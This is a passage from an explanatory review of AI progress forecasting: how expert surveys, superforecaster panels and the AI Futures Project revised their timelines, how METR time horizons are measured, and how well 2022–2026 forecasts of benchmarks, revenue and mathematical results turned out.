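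Grace and colleagues say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon has a specific obstacle in mind, while someone who reads "every task" may think mainly of computer work. This would explain the later dates, though the survey was not designed to test it.

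Smaller changes in wording also matter. AI Impacts gave half the respondents probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. It gave the others periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked for probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. However, AI Impacts used both versions in 2022 as well, and even the later of the two dates in 2023 was earlier than the combined date from 2022. The change in opinion therefore seems real, although the year 2047 depends heavily on how AI Impacts asked the question.

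The headline date also depends on how the researchers combined the answers. They fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. If half the respondents gave a milestone a 5% chance by 2100 and the other half gave it 95%, the average would be 50% and the headline date would be 2100, even though hardly anyone would have chosen that year.

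*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) found a split of this kind in the answers about occupations. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one. When Adamczewski repeated the original method, full automation did not reach an 80% chance until 2843.

His summary combines the two questions and follows the median respondent instead of the average, though he says he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. He advises people to quote the 20% and 80% dates rather than one middle year. He also found that people had reported the date for tasks, which was earlier, far more widely than the date for occupations.

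The earlier date has some support. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they began working in it. Projecting that progress forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for all occupations. But this method assumes that the remaining problems are no harder than those already solved.

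A median from these surveys is therefore better evidence of how opinion changes than of when something will happen. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts says it sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. The group ran a fourth survey in 2024 but in October 2025 still described the results as "coming soon". The 2023 survey appears to be the latest with published results, and its respondents had not yet seen a reasoning model or a useful coding agent.

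### Asking the same people again

Like most of the surveys of scientists, each of these rounds drew mainly new respondents. But in late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had answered in 2016, along with some new respondents. The combined group gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, close to the dates from the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

That agreement may be misleading. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the 2019 survey reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of its data is not directly comparable. The new definition was easier to satisfy because it covered every "or almost every" task. People who expected the easier milestone by 2060 would presumably have named a later date for the original one.

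The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the biology forecasts described earlier, set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 to follow the same people until 2028. At the start, the experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters had been among the most accurate 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The panel has no separate group for biologists, physicists or mathematicians, so most of its "experts" are not the domain experts whose opinions the earlier sections followed.

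In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are an example of level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results.

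| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 in the experts' average is equivalent to one in five experts moving up a whole level while the rest stay put. Participants' actual changes went both ways. Of the participants, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from level 7 to level 8.

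These nine months included the winter when Patro and Feldman found that coding agents could do work that earlier models could not. The small change in the averages does not contradict their accounts, because someone who already expected AI to be as important as electricity could be very impressed by the new agents and still have no reason to choose a different level for 2040.

### Artificial general intelligence by 2050

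In spring 2026 the institute also asked the panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Respondents first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

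Assuming that AGI will arrive before 2100 makes these dates earlier. If the chance of that is 80%, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. For the experts, that happens in about 2057, halfway between their 50% and 75% dates. This is a rough estimate because the median answers to the separate questions may come from different people.

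The experts' 2050 and the 2047 from AI Impacts are forecasts of different milestones by different groups, so the later date doesn't show that three years of progress made experts more cautious. HLMI includes physical work and must be cheaper than people, while the panel's AGI can cost five times as much as people do. The panel therefore gave a later date for what looks like an easier milestone. AI Impacts also surveyed only AI researchers. The panel's milestone is itself uncertain, because a footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute post describes it as outperforming "top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

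The choice of respondents can affect the forecast date more than three years of events can. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly people early in AI careers, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030.

### A percentage that was not a probability

The institute asked its panel of experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", rather than "slow" or "moderate", at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The average answer was 23%. The panel's first report, in November 2025, described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, although the institute had not asked for that probability.

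The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the difference matters. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert thinks 90% of the panel will recognise it. If it does not, 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share of the panel is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

An expert who believes 23% would answer 36% to be right on average, or 20% if they cared only about the likelier outcome. Few respondents probably did this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and titotal reports that one, a superforecaster, later admitted misreading the question.

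The institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It defended the question's format, arguing that nobody will be able to settle objectively in 2030 whether progress was rapid, but that it can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. It added that several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. These are reasonable replies, and titotal did not think the error invalidated the rest of the report. Still, we cannot tell from the corrected wording which question people believed they were answering in 2025. titotal suggested asking for both the probability of rapid progress and the expected vote.

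The scenarios were another problem. One reader objected that even the "slow" one described a great deal of progress, including household robots that load a dishwasher, and put its chance of coming true by 2030 at well under one in a thousand. A member of the institute's team replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. When people disagree this much about what a scenario means, their percentages are estimates of different things.

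### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Survey respondents seldom explain their answers, but some prominent researchers have publicly changed their forecasts and given reasons. In May 2023, after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told The New York Times that he used to think it would take 30 to 50 years or longer for machines to become smarter than people, but no longer did. The same week, he wrote that he now expected it to take 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

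He told MIT Technology Review that large language models have far fewer connections than a human brain yet hold much more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that they might have a better way of learning than the brain does. This reason did not depend on any benchmark. The inference is open to question, since the models were also trained on far more text than any person reads, but he was revising his theory of learning as well as reacting to GPT-4.

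Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and many other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human level. They had thought it was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could be years or decades away. Ranges this wide are hard to check against later events. LeCun, who had followed the field for as long as the other two, did not change his mind about language models.

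### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has published more revisions than anyone else in this section. It became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. In the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland listed their past median dates for AGI, which they now define as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The last row adds the change they announced in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

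| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's date moved from 2060 to 2050 partly because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. In 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later. Kokotajlo cited a new analysis of what models would still lack once they had mastered the benchmarks, and Lifland cited corrections to the group's mathematical model. Both moved their dates earlier again after the coding agents of early 2026. Forecasters who follow the evidence should sometimes move in each direction, though changing a forecast whenever the news changes can make them look unreliable.

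By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast had moved later by between two and three years. Several newspapers reported that he had postponed his forecast from 2027 to the 2030s, but they had compared his old mode, the single most likely year, with his new median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. The two can differ within one forecast. If someone gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025, 10% in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with smaller chances in each later year, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2029. A newspaper that quoted the mode one year and the median the next would report a two-year delay although the forecast had not changed.

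### From April to November 2026

In the April update, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, because of new measurements and a change in his own judgment. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it. The group forecasts its arrival from the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Kokotajlo concluded from the new measurements that this horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

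A simple calculation separates the two effects. The 80% horizon in April 2026 was about 1.5 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, three years of work is 4,000 times as long, or 12 doublings.

| Assumptions | Months needed |
|---|---|
| Three-year horizon, doubling every 5.5 months | 66 |
| Three-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 48 |
| One-year horizon, doubling every 4 months | 42 |

The faster doubling moves the date 18 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another 6. The group's own model lets the doublings speed up, so its dates are earlier and the split between the two effects would differ. Kokotajlo kept his definition of the Automated Coder but changed his mind about which test result would indicate that one had arrived. Others can dispute that judgement even if they accept every measurement.

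In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method that does not use time horizons. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, which Kokotajlo estimated at a factor of 2. He assumed that this factor minus 1 doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a factor of 20. Growth from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The group was surprised that this method and two others gave similar dates. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027, Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030.

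Less than three months later, METR published its report, described earlier, on the faster pace of progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather work with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Their simpler projections gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

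### What arrives on the date

The group's forecasts have used the year 2027 in three ways. From late 2022 to early 2025, it was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. In April 2025 it was the most likely single year, and in November 2026 it became the date for an AI that surpasses people at AI research. For the broader milestone of an AI that could automate all white-collar work, Lifland and colleagues gave chances of between 35% and 65% by the end of 2027. Even Kokotajlo's AGI medians don't all refer to the same milestone, because his November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" and one from 2023 was for the automation of 99% of remote jobs.

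A change of definition is easiest to detect when a forecaster gives dates for both milestones. Someone might expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI in 2030. If they used to quote the AGI date and now quote the earlier one, their forecast seems to have moved by three years, although their opinion hasn't changed. If both dates move a year earlier after a new measurement, the evidence probably caused the change. The AI Futures Project's change in November was a change in the forecast, not the definition, since in August Kokotajlo had given the same superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

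People can accept that evidence and still disagree about what it implies. Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI much later usually doubt the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because they think progress in other fields will have to wait for someone to collect data there. METR's report doesn't cover that step, so it gives them little reason to change their date for AGI, even if they greatly change their date for automated AI research.

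The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, he also suggests that many people who changed their forecasts in November were catching up on months of news they should already have taken into account. If he is right, the date of a revision may not show when the evidence for it appeared.

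## How accurate the forecasts were

Nobody will be able to score most forecasts of general intelligence for years, but the target dates for many forecasts of test scores, company revenue and mathematical results have passed. Forecasters usually underestimated what AI would achieve, and the exceptions help explain their errors.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had come due. The table shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that occurred.

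| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are closely related, because better language models raise all four scores. One wrong assumption about language models could have caused every miss, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. If the results were unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 30,000 chance of seeing all four, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

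The olympiad question shows how a scoring rule penalizes a confident forecast that turns out wrong. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Probability given to gold by 2025 | Penalty if AI wins gold | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 3.77 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 2.45 | 0.09 |
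| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If there had been no gold medal, the superforecasters would have beaten the experts by 0.07. Because there was one, they lost by 1.32, about 20 times as much. Under this rule, the superforecasters' lower forecast is the better choice only if events of this kind happen less than about one time in 21. Another common rule, the Brier score, squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome. It gives the superforecasters a penalty of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, which hardly separates the two groups. How much worse the superforecasters did than the experts depends partly on the scoring rule.

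The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved, but the superforecasters were less accurate on the questions about AI.

### A Millennium Prize problem

In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

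A median year is hard to score, because someone who names 2054 may still have given 2026 a reasonable chance. A probability can be scored, and Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, gave one. He put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, which receives a penalty of 2.7. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted the result. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

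Todd also underestimated progress on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. In August 2025 he forecast a top score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR estimates a model's 50% and 80% horizons from the model's attempts at more than a hundred software tasks. It fits a curve that relates the time skilled people need for a task to the model's chance of success, then finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The two horizons can be far apart. When the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes.

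| Measured | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 h | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | – |
| April 2026 | Best so far | – | 1 h 30 min |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | – | 3 h 6 min |
| November 2026 | Best public model | up to 27 h | – |

On 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published its measurement of Mythos Preview. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. The panel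 had also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, with a median of 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

On 20 November, METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. This figure is not directly comparable with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, which was for the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still held, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The experts' forecast would then have been too low, and Todd's forecast of 6 hours about right. This is only a rough guess, because the ratio varies between models.

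Forecasts of the 50% horizon were more accurate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours. By November, the original forecast looked better than the revision. Even if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the November figure of 27 hours would grow to only about 35 by the end of December. The comparison isn't quite fair to the revision, because Cotra was guessing about tasks like those in METR's older set, and the November figure comes from harder tasks.

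These measurements are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned when it added Mythos Preview that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The human times are uncertain too, because METR averages only the times of people who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so forecasts of the growth rate are easier to score than forecasts of a particular number of hours.

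### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers to forecast how far AI would advance in 2025. Many of the 421 people who took part expected rapid progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
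| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on two other benchmarks and too high on another. They predicted about half of the actual revenue and at least three times as much public concern as there was. They forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, which was higher than Todd's forecast, made some months later, for the end of 2026. Some of them answered after OpenAI's o3 had raised the best score from 2% to 24%, which made rapid progress easier to imagine.

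The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, which explains about 40% of the shortfall in the median forecast. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion. The rest of the shortfall arose because revenue actually grew 4.8 times in a year.

The median survey respondent also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" under its 2023 framework. Epoch AI judged that this happened. Respondents had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. The "high" rating is a judgement about what a model could enable, so it is compatible with the novice trial, in which people with LLMs did little better at laboratory work than people without them.

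People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected them later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, came 41st of 413. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to what people believed about risks by 2100. A good one-year score is therefore weak evidence that someone's twenty-year forecast will be right.

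### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss because it did not happen by the end of 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, about nine months after that deadline. Reaching 90% at one AI company is much easier than reaching it across all code, but the forecast now looks more like a late success than a failure.

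AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was clearly wrong. Two of the other misses are harder to judge. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected agents to "join the workforce" in 2025. The site marks this as missed, although the coding agent Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The verdict depends on what joining a workforce means. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. The number of American radiologists instead rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. This shows that the advice was bad, but the site scored the number of jobs, not whether software reads scans better than doctors do.

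The one success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about olympiad gold by 2025. The bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought this was more likely than Christiano did, so the gold medal may have surprised them both. The site picks what it calls "the loudest" predictions, so its success rate of one in five may not be typical of company leaders.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made many numerical predictions that could be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, by these measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, so a change expected to take a year took about 18 months. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. The best score on software repairs in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted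 $18 billion.

Their forecast of the 80% horizon is harder to grade because the graph they first published contained an error. Progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model it should have shown. People who used the published graph therefore had good reason to think the forecast had failed, while the forecasters could reasonably say that their model was on course. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, even though progress on benchmarks was behind it.

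Others also expected too much from 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments that models would reach a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over a quarter of that.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared how well several groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if it is applied only to Anthropic's code.

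Todd reviewed an article he had published in March 2025 and five forecasts he had made for the expert panel, and compared them with other people's forecasts of the same things. Three of the five results fell within his range, but progress on the other two was much faster than he had predicted. One of these was LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. He forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but models reached 53% a year early. He also reported that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

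This selection may favour Todd's conclusion. He chose what to write about after he knew the results, and computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can train models on those subjects directly. The same 18 months included the novice laboratory trial, in which superforecasters and experts expected far too much of LLMs. An older analysis for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, also suggests that accuracy depends on what is being forecast. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, numbers of papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

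Benchmarks also make large underestimates easier than large overestimates. If the best score so far is 2%, a forecast of 10% can be 80 points too low but only about 8 points too high. Developers usually make new benchmarks hard enough that current models fail, so forecasts tend to start from a low score.

Todd partly answers this. AI companies' revenue, which isn't a benchmark or easy to train for, grew faster than almost everyone expected. He also reports that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. His evidence supports the claim that people underestimated progress on measurable technical tasks and the revenue from it, but not that they underestimate everything about AI.

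In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) disputes how much the technical measures mean. He compares extrapolated METR horizons with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's work with AI. He puts the extrapolated 80% horizon for 1 September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

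The extrapolation is probably several times too high. It uses a general index of model ability, and METR's report in November gave about 27 hours for the 50% horizon, not the 80% horizon. But even an 80% horizon of 5 hours would differ from OpenAI's figure by a factor of about 25. Some of that gap may come from tasks that nobody could do as described, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the internal tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR has also long warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and that its figures for how long tasks take humans are for people new to the project.

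METR's November update included some less clear-cut tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI tests, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts of slow progress on work like this have been more accurate than forecasts of slow progress on FrontierMath.

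### Why forecasts of AI came out low

Forecasters may extend an exponential trend as if it were a straight line, and the panel's forecast for the 80% horizon can be used to test this. That horizon grew from 25 minutes to 1.5 hours between August 2025 and April 2026, and the table extends it to the end of 2026 in three ways. METR (2026) reports doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023 for the 50% horizon, and finds very similar trends for the 80% horizon.

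| Method | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| The same number of minutes added each month | 2.6 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours |

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is closer to the slower exponential than to the straight line. They seem to have expected exponential growth to continue at the old rate, although it had sped up. The revenue forecasts may show the same mistake. Many respondents to the AI Digest survey seemed to be extrapolating growth of two to three times a year, though most of their explanations were vague. Todd describes a similar error in his own forecasts. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster recent trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. But he also admits to some straight-line thinking about benchmarks, because he had not fully appreciated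 that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

AI time horizons doubled faster after models passed 30 minutes. A slowdown would have been a reasonable prediction in 2024 for someone who knew what Fithian (2026) later reported in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were almost as easy for AI as 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

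Forecasters may also have erred because they had little experience with current models. AI experts did better than superforecasters, and the AI Digest's enthusiasts did well on benchmarks, which fits this explanation. But none of these comparisons measured how much each person used the models, and experts differ from superforecasters in many other ways. Lack of use also does not explain the 2022 misses very well, because ChatGPT was not yet available. Cotra works with such measurements professionally, yet she changed a good forecast into what looks like a worse one.

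Earlier hype may have made people cautious. Forecasts like Musk's, and Hinton's about radiologists, gave people a reason to discount later ones. Todd reports that many readers accused him of believing company leaders' hype in his March 2025 article, though its numbers proved too low. If hype did make participants in the 2022 tournament cautious, they were cautious only about AI. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

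AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. About six years after the 2016 AI Impacts survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the survey's forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. A fixed bias against AI would have made those forecasts too slow as well. Most of the large errors since then concern a period when progress sped up.

The superforecasters' usual methods may also have worked against them. People who forecast wars and elections learn to start from how often something has happened before and adjust only a little. This habit earns good scores on most questions. In the tournament, predicting that nothing would change did at least as well as the typical participant over all the questions, partly because many concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Predicting that current trends would continue was also hard to beat.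 But an AI had never won olympiad gold, so starting from past frequency would lead to a very low probability, and the superforecasters gave one.
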